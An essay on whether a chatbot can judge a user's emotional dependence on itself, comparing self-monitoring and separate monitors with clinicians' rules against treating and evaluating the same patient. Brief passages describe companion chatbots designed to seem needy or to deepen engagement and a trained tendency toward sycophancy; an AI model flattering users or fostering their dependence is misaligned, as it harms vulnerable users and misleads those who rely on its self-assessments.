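# Can an AI system assess a relationship in which it is itself a party?

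## What it means to assess dependence on oneself

Some people who talk with AI chatbots about their feelings come to depend on them. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) describes a survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A third of that group considered the AI a friend. Many of these people may be fine, but somebody has to work out which ones are not. The chatbot is an obvious candidate because it is present for every conversation, but it is also what the person may be depending on.

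Suppose a user has talked to a chatbot most evenings for several months. One night she writes that it is the only one who understands her, and then asks whether she relies on it too much. The chatbot might reassure her, tell her that she does, or ask when she last saw her friends, but it is less clear whether it is fit to answer. She could answer for herself, but she asked because she was not sure. Someone else could read the conversations and give an opinion, though she did not ask for that and might not welcome it.

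The participating model is the AI model talking with her. It is self-monitoring when it rates or reports on its own conduct or its relationship with her. A separate monitor is any system that reads the conversation from outside and rates it, even if it runs on the same underlying model.

### Reliance and dependence

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort or help with one's feelings. Like turning to a friend or a diary, it need not be harmful. Dependence is reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy; some studies call it overreliance. Someone who talks through a bad day with a chatbot and then phones her sister relies on it. If she has stopped phoning her sister because the chatbot is easier, or has tried to stop using it and failed, her reliance begins to look like dependence.

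The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sets a fairly high threshold for emotional dependence. It defines it as involving intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and patterns of thought and feeling such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings. If dependence can include self-deception, the most dependent people may also give the least reliable answers when asked about it.

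Frequent use is different from either. An hour a day can be idle fun for one person, a bit of extra reassurance for another, and the main way a third gets through the evening. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes this point about measuring reliance in older people. Affection is also different, because a person can be fond of a chatbot, name it and look forward to talking to it while keeping full control over when she does.

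People can also rely on a language model in a purely intellectual way. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey in which 39% of American users of language models said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. That may well be a problem, but it is different from that of the woman in the example, whose message is about being understood.

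She has revealed affection, and the word "only" suggests exclusivity. She has not said whether she could stop, or what has happened to the rest of her life.

### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

Researchers do not agree on what to call the condition she is worried about. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use and finds that they use "reliance", "dependence" and "addiction" for overlapping things, sometimes as synonyms. One 2025 study treats AI dependency as a form of behavioral addiction. Another 2025 study distinguishes the two on the grounds that dependence is generally less severe.

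The questionnaires are worse than the definitions. One scale includes items on whether people find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, whether ChatGPT is like an intimate friend, and whether they always prefer to use it to find information. The first item concerns loss of control, the second concerns affection, and the third may show only that the person finds the tool useful, yet the scale adds them into a single score. Six of the 37 studies were meant to examine emotional dependence. Dagnino and colleagues judged that only one of the six used questions that mainly measured it, and that four measured something closer to compulsive behavior.

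Dependence is loosely defined, so estimates of it vary widely. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey in which Zhang and colleagues classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's own estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The populations surely differ, but hardly enough to explain a 500-fold gap, so most of it must come from what each group decided to count.

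A second review, by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, questions whether the terms "attachment" and "addiction" fit people's relationships with AI. Dolan (2026) describes it in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. In addiction, a person loses control over a habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or carries on despite conflict and real harm. Impram and colleagues applied these criteria to 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies fall short of showing either true attachment or a distinct addiction.

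One of the 12, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, shows how the shortfall arises. 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. That is good evidence that lonely students felt supported, but it does not by itself show that any of them used Replika as a secure base or had lost control.

The review is narrative, with no statistical pooling, and its set of studies is small and admittedly incomplete. The team had lost the records of its original database search and had to check each source again. More importantly, the review's finding is about what researchers have measured so far. People could be forming attachments in the full sense that the studies did not test for.

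Some researchers apply the concepts of attachment and addiction to chatbot use. Fan Yang, a psychologist at Waseda University, told Cosmos in *Is your chatbot your friend?* that generative AI now offers a sense of security as well as information, which resembles what attachment theory describes as the basis for secure relationships. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use within a behavioral addiction framework. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes an analysis of 334 posts and comments from 14 online boards, in which users wrote of chatbots dominating their thoughts and of failed attempts to quit. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on one forum described grief, anger and loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*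 likens these reactions to withdrawal but allows that they may not be clinically diagnosable.

These reports are hard to dismiss, and the distress in them sounds real. But people who write online about being hooked are not a representative sample of users, and an experience can resemble a symptom without meeting a diagnostic criterion. The skeptics have the stronger argument about what researchers have shown, though they have not ruled out that some users are addicted.

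An assessor does not have to settle this dispute. One can notice that a woman has given up her friends for a chatbot without deciding whether attachment theory applies to her. But because the dispute is unsettled, there is no official diagnosis to check an assessment against. When someone reports that a model or a clinician detects dependence accurately, that accuracy is agreement with a definition somebody chose.

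### What the model has to go on

A language model consists of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The company that runs the model keeps many copies running at once, each called an instance. The instance that answers the woman in the example and the instance that helps a stranger with a tax form have the same weights, but neither has access to the other's conversation.

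While composing a reply, an instance can read only its context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or documents that the surrounding software adds. The context has a maximum length. Last month's conversations are not in the weights, so the instance has no access to them unless something puts them into the context. A product's memory feature does this by saving notes or old transcripts and inserting some of them when a new conversation begins. Without it, the instance can read only tonight's part of the woman's several months of conversation.

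A model that reads one exchange at a time is badly placed to detect dependence, which takes time to develop. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying how people slide from ordinary tasks into emotional support, which many users do within a few days, often without meaning to. Unhealthy attachments can then build up through repeated exchanges that look harmless one at a time. Giving the model memory would help it detect this pattern, but memory may also have helped to produce the dependence. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* lists it among the features that companies design into AI companions to deepen engagement.

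The relationship can also outlast the model. A company may replace a companion's weights or rewrite its instructions while keeping its name. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. The user sees one companion, though it may have run as thousands of instances and on several sets of weights.

### Being a party

The objection to letting the chatbot answer is that it is a party to the relationship. That can mean at least three things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

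The simplest problem is that the model took part in the conversation. It has only the information about the woman that she chose to give it. Its own earlier replies are also in the context, so any judgment about the relationship is partly a judgment about text it wrote. If this is the problem, having someone who was not in the conversation read it may be enough.

An AI that is a party to the relationship may also have helped cause the dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes chatbots that unlock new abilities when the user visits more often, and others programmed to appear needy, so that users feel obliged to check on them daily. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), who followed people over a month of exposure, see early signs that AI optimized for immediate appeal can create a self-reinforcing demand for more of it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in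 *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week randomized experiment with 981 people, varying whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal. However, they detected no significant effect of these conditions on either emotional dependence or problematic use. Voice and topic differ from needy programming, so the findings do not flatly conflict, but they suggest that one should not assume the model's manner is to blame in every case. Where design is to blame, a second copy of the same model is a doubtful judge, because it may not flag problems in replies it would have written itself.

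An assessor may also have a stake in the verdict. A therapist loses income when a client leaves, and a company that sells a chatbot may lose a subscriber if the chatbot tells her to use it less. A model's verdict can be biased whether or not the model itself wants anything, because training can leave it with sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The remedy for a stake is an assessor who gains nothing from either answer. That depends on who pays and trains the assessor, and has little to do with who was in the conversation.

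Taking part in a relationship, being responsible for it and having a stake in it do not always occur together. Suppose the company replaced the weights last week. The new model takes part in the relationship but was not involved in the months when it formed. An engineer who designed the daily reminders may share the blame, and may also own stock in the company, without ever having talked to the woman. A monitor run by the same company takes no part in the conversation but still has the company's stake.

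### What "assessing" covers

"Assess" is an equally crowded word. In the example it covers four jobs.

The least demanding task is noticing that the remark "the only one who understands me" deserves attention. Rating severity is harder because it requires information that the remark alone doesn't provide, such as whether she has tried to cut down, whom she has stopped seeing, and how she compares with other people who talk to a chatbot every evening.

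Acting on the rating means doing something different because of it. Lindahl writes that the Carnegie Mellon team is considering interventions such as alerting users that an interaction could be unhealthy and changing how the chatbot responds. Hong Shen, one of the researchers, says the team is trying to find the right moment to intervene, which is a separate problem from recognizing that something is wrong. Reporting means telling someone else, such as the company's safety staff, a parent if the user is a minor, or perhaps a clinician. A mistake in noticing does little harm if nobody acts on it, but a mistaken report could disclose the user's confidences without her consent.

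When a user asks a model whether she relies on it too much, the model can't easily assess the relationship without also affecting it. If it says she is fine, the reassurance comes from the system she may depend on. If it says she relies on it too much, she may feel rejected by the only one she thinks understands her, and not ask again. A separate monitor can rate the conversation without affecting how she feels, though someone must then decide what to do with the rating.

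There are four main answers to the question of who should judge a user's dependence on a model. The first, the clinical answer, is that a party to the relationship should not, partly because of countertransference, a therapist's own emotional reactions to a client, which can distort judgment. The second is that the model can judge, since it is already there and can respond while the user is still typing. The third is that the user judges best because she alone knows whether she still sees her friends, although under Bengio and colleagues' definition, self-deception may be part of her trouble. The fourth is that a separate monitor should judge because it reads from outside and has no relationship to protect, though it cannot learn what the user never typed.

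The answer can differ from job to job. The participating model might notice the remark but leave the rating to a monitor, and the woman might make the final decision about whether anyone else hears about it.

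## Why clinicians separate treating from evaluating

Clinicians have argued most about evaluating their own patients when the evaluation is for a court. Suppose a woman in therapy after an assault sues her attacker. Her lawyer needs an expert to tell the court how badly the assault harmed her, and her therapist has listened to her every week for a year. Strasburger, Gutheil and Brodsky argue in *On Wearing Two Hats* (1997) that the therapist should decline to serve as the expert whenever possible.

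A therapist who agrees to evaluate her own patient for a legal purpose, which is called a forensic evaluation, takes on a dual role because she is both treating and evaluating the same person. The lawyer gets the professional who knows the patient best and saves the cost of hiring another one. The patient doesn't have to repeat a painful story to a stranger she has no reason to trust. People could defend a chatbot's assessment of its own user in much the same way, since the chatbot is already there, has heard the story and costs nothing extra.

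Strasburger and colleagues object to a patient's therapist testifying as an expert witness, but they accept her testifying as a fact witness. As a fact witness, she reports what she observed and did, including the diagnosis she made. An expert witness also offers opinions on legal questions, such as whether an assault caused the patient's symptoms.

### Belief and doubt

A therapist tries to heal the patient, while a forensic examiner helps a court settle a dispute and may hurt the person he examines. Because of his testimony, that person can lose money, liberty or, in a capital case, their life. The examiner has still done his job if he testified honestly, whereas a therapist whose testimony had the same result would have harmed her own patient.

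The therapist and the examiner also look for different kinds of truth. Strasburger and colleagues describe therapy as a search for narrative truth, an account of events that makes sense of the patient's life, whereas a court needs historical truth. A therapist may deliberately, if provisionally, believe even implausible things because she is trying to see the world as the patient sees it. Over time she hopes to guide the patient to a more objective view, but believing the patient may keep her from noticing when he exaggerates symptoms to win a lawsuit. The examiner has to find out whether events happened, so he doubts even plausible claims.

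Treating a patient also limits what a therapist can properly conclude. She may be reasonably certain that the patient has post-traumatic stress disorder without being reasonably certain that abuse by the patient's father caused it. Strasburger and colleagues say that clinicians who are new to the courts often treat these two conclusions as equivalent, and that the mistake does real damage.

The woman from the earlier example told her chatbot that it was the only one who understood her. A good listener would take that as a description of how she feels, while an examiner would want to find out whether it was true and might start by talking to her sister.

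### Whose side the professional is on

A therapist sides with the part of the patient that wants to change, which often means helping her accept some responsibility for her own life or forgive someone. A patient who is suing is trying to assign responsibility to somebody else, and forgiveness does not help her case. An examiner evaluating her for the lawsuit may also focus on what is wrong with her, while a therapist would look for what is healthy and build on it.

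Empathy makes the conflict worse. Examiners need some of it, since people talk more freely to someone who seems to understand them. But an examinee who felt understood may feel betrayed by the report. The psychiatrist Alan Stone, whom Strasburger and colleagues cite, thought that an examiner should withdraw if the examination turned into a therapeutic encounter. This concern should be much greater for a therapist who has empathized with a patient for a year than for an examiner who has spent a few hours with a stranger.

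Therapy depends on the patient being able to say anything without penalty. Once her therapist is also her evaluator, she has to consider how each remark will affect the case. The therapist therefore loses some of the intimate knowledge that made the therapist seem like the best expert.

### Outside sources and money

A forensic examiner routinely reads medical, school and employment records, and interviews relatives, co-workers and sometimes police officers. He may also watch the person being evaluated at home or at work. A therapist rarely does any of this, because a patient whose stories were being checked with the neighbors might well ask whether her therapist believed her.

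Therapists also have a financial stake, because a therapist who testifies that a patient will need years of treatment is predicting her own income. Strasburger and colleagues compare this to a contingency fee, which depends on the outcome of the case. Forensic psychiatrists and psychologists regard such fees as unethical.

Hiring an outside examiner does not eliminate this kind of problem, because an examiner who has no relationship with the patient may still have one with whoever pays him. Strasburger and colleagues describe "forensic identification", in which examiners unintentionally adopt the viewpoint of the lawyers who retained them.

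This argument is about how the two jobs work. Strasburger and colleagues reviewed the literature, ethics codes and opinion surveys. They did not compare treating therapists' evaluations with those of outsiders, so they leave open the empirical question of how accurately therapists judge their own cases. I think the article convincingly establishes that the habits that make someone good at one job get in the way of the other.

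### The professional rules

The psychologist Stuart Greenberg and the law professor Daniel Shuman reached the same conclusion in the same year, in *Irreconcilable Conflict Between Therapeutic and Forensic Roles*. They set out ten differences between the roles, including whose client the person is, how closely the professional scrutinizes what the person says, and how a critical judgment affects the relationship. A therapist who judges a patient harshly may lose the patient's trust, and with it the treatment. An examiner doesn't run that risk because he isn't treating the person. In *When Worlds Collide* (2007), they explained that they had wanted to improve the help psychologists give both to patients in litigation and to courts.

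A guideline from the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law (AAPL), the professional body for forensic psychiatrists, already advised psychiatrists to generally avoid evaluating their own patients for legal purposes. It explained that an evaluation usually requires interviews with other people, and that testimony may damage the therapeutic relationship. Both reasons apply even if the psychiatrist is unbiased.

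AAPL's *Ethics Guidelines for the Practice of Forensic Psychiatry* (2005), still posted on its *Ethics Guidelines* page, give further reasons for psychiatrists not to do forensic evaluations of their own patients. An evaluation may make private information public and subject the patient to damaging cross-examination, and the conflict between the roles may undermine both the evaluation and the psychiatrist's credibility. But AAPL only advises psychiatrists to "generally avoid" the dual role. It accepts that the role may be unavoidable in disability evaluations, workers' compensation cases, civil commitment and guardianship hearings, or places where no other psychiatrist is available.

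The American Psychological Association (APA) has a broader and more conditional rule. Psychologists must refrain from a multiple relationship if it could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or otherwise risks exploiting or harming the person. APA states that multiple relationships without those risks are not unethical. If the law or an institution requires a psychologist to serve in more than one role in a legal proceeding, she must explain at the outset what each role involves and how far confidentiality extends. The draft revision, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps essentially the same test. It was still a draft in August 2026, when APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* listed a convention session on it.

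APA's *Specialty Guidelines for Forensic Psychology* (2011, extended through 2026) advise a psychologist who is asked to treat and evaluate the same person to disclose the risk and try to refer one of the jobs to someone else. If she can't, they suggest she consider separating the two services widely in time, asking the court for direction and consulting knowledgeable colleagues.

Simon and Wettstein (1997) are stricter about personal ties. Under their guidelines for forensic examinations, the examiner should have no previous, current or future personal relationship with the examinee.

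### What therapists still judge

Although clinicians separate treating from evaluating, therapists do assess their clients' attachment to them, and many treat this as a central part of the work. Psychodynamic therapists look for transference, in which a client directs feelings and expectations from earlier relationships at the therapist. If a client panics whenever her therapist goes on vacation, the therapist will want to discuss the panic with her and doesn't need a colleague's permission to do so.

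Therapists also have to decide when to end therapy, even though ending it means losing a client. The APA requires psychologists to stop once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs therapy, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by continuing.

Treating clinicians do make some serious judgments in legal matters. They assess whether a patient is competent to consent to treatment, which Strasburger and colleagues regard as an inherent part of clinical care. They also petition courts to hospitalize patients against their will. In doing so, a clinician openly advocates for the patient's safety. She usually testifies to what she saw, and the court decides. The APA says that a therapist's testimony about a patient's diagnosis, progress and prognosis would not ordinarily count as forensic practice.

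The clinical norm therefore allows therapists to judge a relationship they are part of. A therapist's impression is evidence, sometimes the best available, but it should not be the only or final measure when a lot depends on the answer. If a client asked whether she relied on her therapist too much, the therapist would discuss the question in the session. These rules would not require a chatbot to refuse the same question.

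### Countertransference

Objectivity is a problem in therapy even when no court is involved. In a 1910 lecture on the prospects of psychoanalysis, Sigmund Freud introduced the term countertransference for the feelings that a patient stirs up in the analyst's unconscious. He regarded these feelings as an obstacle that the analyst had to recognize and overcome. He thought an analyst could get no further with a patient than his own complexes and resistances allowed. Freud first recommended self-analysis, and in 1937 he suggested that analysts go back into analysis themselves every five years or so.

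In *On Counter-Transference* (1950), Paula Heimann argued that the analyst's emotional response was one of the most important tools for understanding the patient. One of her patients announced, three weeks into his analysis, that he was going to marry a woman he had only recently met. Heimann noticed that she felt more worried than she could explain, and treated the worry as a clue to something about him that she had not yet understood. She thought analysts should hold on to such feelings and compare them with what the patient says and does, rather than act on them or unload them on the patient.

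A therapist's worry may reflect something about the patient, or it may come from her own past. She has to work out which, using the same mind that produced the worry. Strasburger and colleagues suspect that unexamined countertransference helped drive some therapists in the "recovered memory" cases to urge patients to take to court matters that they might have resolved better in therapy.

*Countertransference Management and Effective Psychotherapy* (2018), by Jeffrey Hayes, Charles Gelso and colleagues, later pooled research on these reactions and whether therapists can manage them. Stronger countertransference reactions were associated with slightly worse outcomes (a correlation of -0.16 across 14 studies). Therapists with more of the qualities thought to help manage these reactions, such as self-insight and the ability to manage anxiety, had fewer of them (-0.27 across 13 studies). Successful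 management was associated with better outcomes (0.39 across nine studies).

The last figure is encouraging, but those nine studies covered only 392 participants, and a correlation doesn't show that therapists' management of their reactions caused the improvement. Researchers often ask supervisors to rate how well a therapist manages her reactions, and a supervisor who knows that a therapy is going well may also give the therapist credit for self-control. Still, it is telling that researchers ask supervisors instead of relying on the therapist's own account.

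### Supervision and self-checks

In supervision, a therapist discusses her cases with another clinician, usually a more senior one, who can notice things she has missed. The American Psychiatric Association recommends seeking consultation or supervision and separating roles that may conflict. APA's draft code includes peer consultation and other feedback as part of self-assessment, so psychologists are supposed to involve other people even when they assess themselves.

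Supervisors usually rely on the therapist's own account of the therapy, which weakens supervision. Nicholas Ladany, Clara Hill and colleagues asked 108 trainee therapists in 1996 what they had kept from their supervisors. About 97% had withheld something, and 44% had withheld clinical mistakes. Trainees have unusual reasons to keep quiet, since their supervisors also grade them, and much of what they withheld concerned the supervisor rather than the client. But even a therapist who likes her supervisor may not mention that she has grown too fond of a client's admiration, and she may not have noticed it herself. Recordings of sessions help, but only if someone has time to listen to them.

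A therapist can also question herself in a structured way. Richard Epstein and Robert Simon published the Exploitation Index in 1990 as an early warning of boundary violations in therapy. The therapist rates how often she has done or felt various things, such as finding it painfully difficult to agree when a patient wants to come less often or finish therapy. One would want to ask a chatbot a similar question about a user who is trying to use it less.

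Epstein, Simon and Gary Kay later surveyed 532 psychiatrists with the index. Of these, 43% said at least one question had alerted them to a boundary violation, and 29% said it had prompted them to plan specific changes in how they practiced. So a party to a relationship can catch some of its own errors if somebody else writes the questions. The survey can't show how many errors the psychiatrists missed, because nobody checked their answers against what happened in their offices. A therapist who is knowingly exploiting a patient can also lie when answering.

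### The dissent

Many forensic psychiatrists did not consider it a problem to treat and evaluate the same person. Weinstock (1989), in *Perceptions of Ethical Problems by Forensic Psychiatrists*, surveyed members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law (AAPL) and the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. Strasburger and colleagues report that both groups rated this dual role the least significant of 28 potential ethical problems. In the Academy of Forensic Sciences group, 71.0% saw no ethical problem in it and 14.5% saw one. In a smaller survey three years earlier, two-thirds of forensic psychiatrists called conflicting loyalties a significant issue, but only three of 51 mentioned the dual role.

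Weinstock and two colleagues went back to AAPL's members in 1991 with 12 controversial proposals for new guidelines. The least popular would have extended the warning about current patients to former patients. The researchers attributed its unpopularity to a recognition that the dual role was sometimes "both necessary and appropriate".

These surveys seriously weaken the claim that separating the roles is settled clinical wisdom. However, they are more than 30 years old, and they recorded opinions about ethics, not the quality of evaluations. The psychiatrists surveyed were also not entirely impartial, since they were asked about a practice common in their own field. AAPL's 2005 guidelines gave more reasons for avoiding the dual role than the old ones had, so the official position did not move toward the view of the surveyed majority.

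The published defenses of combining treatment and evaluation are more useful than the head counts. Robert Miller argued in 1990 that strict separation was unworkable, and even inadvisable, in public practice. A psychiatrist in a prison or state hospital answers to society as well as to the patient, and the patient often has limited confidentiality from the start. Terry Heltzel argued in 2007 that the two roles are compatible, in the same journal issue as Greenberg and Shuman's second article.

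In a letter titled *Psychotherapist Versus Expert Witness*, Harold Bursztajn accepted AAPL's guideline but disputed some of the reasoning behind it. Strasburger and colleagues had claimed that an examiner's direct questions were inconsistent with the open, evenly distributed attention of a psychodynamic therapist. Bursztajn thought clinicians needed such attention in both roles, partly to keep countertransference from shaping their questions. He also thought that multiple roles had become unavoidable as insurers and other third parties took over more of health care, and that a clinician facing an unavoidable conflict should explain it to the patient and discuss how the patient wanted to use the relationship. In the same journal's *Letters to the Editor*, another correspondent argued that absolute confidentiality was already a fiction and that empathy was as essential to a forensic evaluation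 as to therapy.

Strict separation is hardest to defend in a town with only one psychiatrist. If she won't evaluate her own patient, perhaps nobody will, and the patient may lose a disability claim. Strasburger and colleagues accept this exception but ask her to be careful, especially about confidentiality. Bursztajn, however, called geography and institutional policy standard excuses, and wanted clinicians to talk through the conflict with the patient instead of relying on those excuses.

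The dissenters show that the dual role can be tolerable when the alternative is worse and the patient understands the arrangement, but they do not show that it has no drawbacks. A patient who gives informed consent knows that her therapist may be a poor judge of her case, but her knowing this does not improve the therapist's judgment.

### From the therapist to the model

Clinicians' reasons for separating the two roles were meant for human beings, and some depend on that more than others. Some rest on the clinician having a stake, most obviously the fee, but with a chatbot that stake belongs to the developer. Only tests of models can show whether training leaves them lenient about their own conduct. Forensic identification, the tendency of evaluators to adopt the view of the side that hired them, is a reason to ask whether a separate monitor would also be lenient if the developer pays for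 it.

Most of the other reasons come from the conflict between the purposes of treating and evaluating, and they apply to a model whether or not it has feelings or interests. A developer that instructs a chatbot to be warm and to take the user's account seriously gives it something like the therapist's job. If the developer also tells it to doubt that account and rate the user's dependence, it adds the examiner's job, and a reply that does one job well may do the other badly.

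But a company can separate the two roles by starting a fresh instance of the same model, giving it the transcript and instructing it only to evaluate. A therapist has no equivalent option, because she cannot set aside the year she has spent with a patient. The clash of purposes is therefore a good argument against having one instance comfort and evaluate a user in the same conversation, but a much weaker argument against having a separate instance of the same model do the evaluation.

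Loss of frankness is a problem for outside monitoring too. A clinical examiner stays out of the therapy room, conducts his own interview, and begins by explaining its purpose. A separate monitor that reads everything a user types to her chatbot is more like an examiner listening at the therapist's door. The user may hold back if she knows about the monitor, and if she doesn't know, she hasn't consented to it. People who cite the separation of roles to support outside monitoring tend to overlook this.

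AAPL's worry about damaging the therapeutic relationship is harder to apply to a chatbot. It assumes that the treatment is worth protecting, which is usually a fair assumption for a therapist, but with a chatbot the dispute is about whether the relationship is good for the user at all. An abrupt verdict could still hurt her, especially if she has nobody else to talk to. That is a reason for the chatbot to be careful in what it says, but not much of a reason to keep the assessment from her.

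The remaining reason is that a therapist lacks outside information, and this applies fully to the model. The chatbot can ask the user about her sister, but it can't ask the sister. A forensic examiner knows more than a therapist about what happened because he collects records and talks to people, not because he is outside the relationship. A monitor that reads only the chatbot's transcript may be somewhat more detached, but it has no more information than the chatbot does.

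Countertransference does not apply straightforwardly to a language model, because nobody knows whether one has anything like an emotional reaction. But a modest version of Heimann's idea may still apply. If a chatbot's replies to a user have become steadily more affectionate over three months, that change is evidence about the relationship, whatever caused it.

Supervision could work better for models than it does for therapists. A therapist's supervisor depends on what the therapist remembers and is willing to disclose, but a company that keeps transcripts can show a reviewer every word. The reviewer would still need the user's permission, or another good justification, to read them.

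The exception that lets the only psychiatrist in town both treat and evaluate a patient fits chatbots poorly, because a company that already runs thousands of instances can always run another to do the evaluation. But there are far too few clinicians to evaluate everyone who confides in a chatbot, and without an assessment by a machine, many users would realistically get none.

The forensic rules also concern opinions that can lead people to lose money, custody of their children or their freedom. A chatbot's closest equivalent is reporting a user to someone else, and the clinical argument for a separate evaluator is strongest there. The argument is weakest for noticing possible problems, since a therapist is expected to ask right away when a client says that nobody else understands her.

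## How well therapists judge their own cases

Psychologists have used surveys, prediction studies and therapists' own notes to test how accurately therapists judge their cases. Therapists are poor at spotting clients who are getting worse. Their mistakes about the therapeutic relationship are more complicated, and are often not in their own favor.

### Skill and success rates

*An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers* (Walfish, McAlister and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey mailed to 500 clinicians in private practice, of whom 129 responded. They rated their own skill against that of colleagues with similar credentials. On average, they placed themselves at about the 80th percentile. A quarter placed themselves at the 90th percentile or higher, and none placed themselves below the 50th.

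Engineers overrate themselves too. Walfish and colleagues cite a 1980 study of 92 engineers at General Electric, whose average self-rating was the 78th percentile. Only two placed themselves in the bottom half. Engineers don't have therapeutic relationships, so inflated self-ratings look like an ordinary human habit. Therapists would probably overrate themselves even if their relationships with clients didn't affect their judgment.

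The clinicians also estimated how their clients fared. On average they thought that 77% improved and fewer than 4% got worse, and nearly half said that none got worse. Walfish and colleagues compared these estimates with results from a sample of 6,000 patients in routine care, of whom about a third improved and 8% got worse. The gap is large, but nobody checked how these clinicians' clients had done, and a clinician may count someone as improved who would fall short of a researcher's statistical threshold.

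*Factors related to psychotherapists' self-assessment when treating anxiety and other disorders* (Parker and Waller, 2014) reports a similar survey, to which 195 of 801 clinicians replied. Most again rated themselves above their peers, though less extremely than in the earlier survey, and reported exceptionally good results. Parker and Waller warn that this may not be bias, since skilled clinicians may have been more willing to reply. The same may be true of the earlier survey, which had a response rate of 26%.

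Parker and Waller's clinicians also rated their teams above their peers. If that is a bias, it does not depend on having treated the client, so a colleague at the same clinic who has no relationship with her may still think too well of how the clinic treats people.

### Predicting which clients will get worse

A therapist with an inflated opinion of her skill might still judge a particular client correctly. In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) tested this with 40 therapists, half trainees and half experienced professionals. At the end of each session over three weeks, the therapists predicted whether the client would finish treatment worse off than at the start, and judged whether the client was already worse. The researchers compared the predictions, which covered 550 clients, with those of a statistical rule that used only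 the clients' questionnaire answers.

The questionnaire, the OQ-45, has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships, work or school, and satisfaction with life. A client counts as deteriorated if her score ends at least 14 points worse than it began and outside the normal range. The rule compares each new score with the usual course of recovery for people who started treatment in a similar state, and raises an alarm if the client has fallen too far behind.

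Michael Lambert, one of the researchers, reports the therapists' results in his *Presidential address* (2007). The therapists predicted that three of the 550 clients would deteriorate, and were right about one. Forty clients deteriorated, so the therapists identified only 2.5% of them, even though they knew the questionnaire and its cutoffs and knew that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate. They would have been right slightly more often if they had predicted that no one would deteriorate. *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (Lambert, 2016) adds that the one correct prediction came from a trainee.

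The rule did far better, though the published figures differ. Lambert's address gives 77%, which would be about 31 of the 40 clients. Hannan and colleagues' abstract gives 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* (de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz, 2022) reports that the questionnaire test in the same experiment covered only 492 clients, of whom 36 deteriorated, and that the rule identified 86% of those by the third session. That is 31 of 36, so the researchers may have divided the same 31 clients by different totals. The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because by the end of treatment the scores the rule uses are close to the scores that define the outcome.

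The rule also raised many false alarms. Across Lambert's studies, only about one in five of the clients it flagged later deteriorated. Lambert acknowledges that the comparison favored the rule, because the OQ-45 was used both to predict deterioration and to define it. Such a form may also miss some deterioration. According to *Deterioration in mental health*, patients can feel an overwhelming depletion and lose the ability to function in ways that symptom measures alone don't capture.

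Still, the measure alone can't explain why the therapists caught only one client in 40. They correctly judged that 16 clients were worse off than at the start, but did not use this to predict how treatment would end. Perhaps they assumed that clients often get worse before they get better. Lambert says this is rare, but *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* found that about 20% of the patients who had clearly worsened by the fourth session finished treatment clearly improved. The numbers in that study were small, but such recoveries may happen often enough to keep therapists hopeful.

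Therapists may do better at other predictions. A blog post, *Can clinicians predict drop-out and treatment outcome?* (2020), describes a study with usable data on 258 clients. When clinicians predicted that a client would not come back after the first session, they were right 80% of the time, while symptom questionnaires did not predict dropout. The 80% figure does not account for departures the clinicians failed to predict. But whether a client returns presumably depends in part on how she took to the therapist, and the therapist was there to observe her reaction.

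### Noticing that a client has gotten worse

Noticing that a client is worse today should be easier than predicting how she will be in three months. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) checked therapists' session notes for signs that they had noticed clients getting worse. The study took place at a university counseling center where clients filled in the OQ-45 before each session, but therapists got no systematic alerts about the scores. The researchers selected 70 sessions in which a client had scored at least 14 points worse than at intake, with the same therapist both times.

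Only 15 of the 70 notes (21%) recorded that the client had gotten worse. Another six mentioned the questionnaire score without comment, so those therapists may have known about the decline.

The therapists may have forgotten how the client was doing several weeks earlier, having seen dozens of other clients since. So Hatfield and colleagues looked at 41 more sessions, at which the client's score was at least 30 points worse than at the previous session, more than twice the change that counts as reliable. The therapists recorded worsening of any kind in their notes for 13 of those sessions, or 32%.

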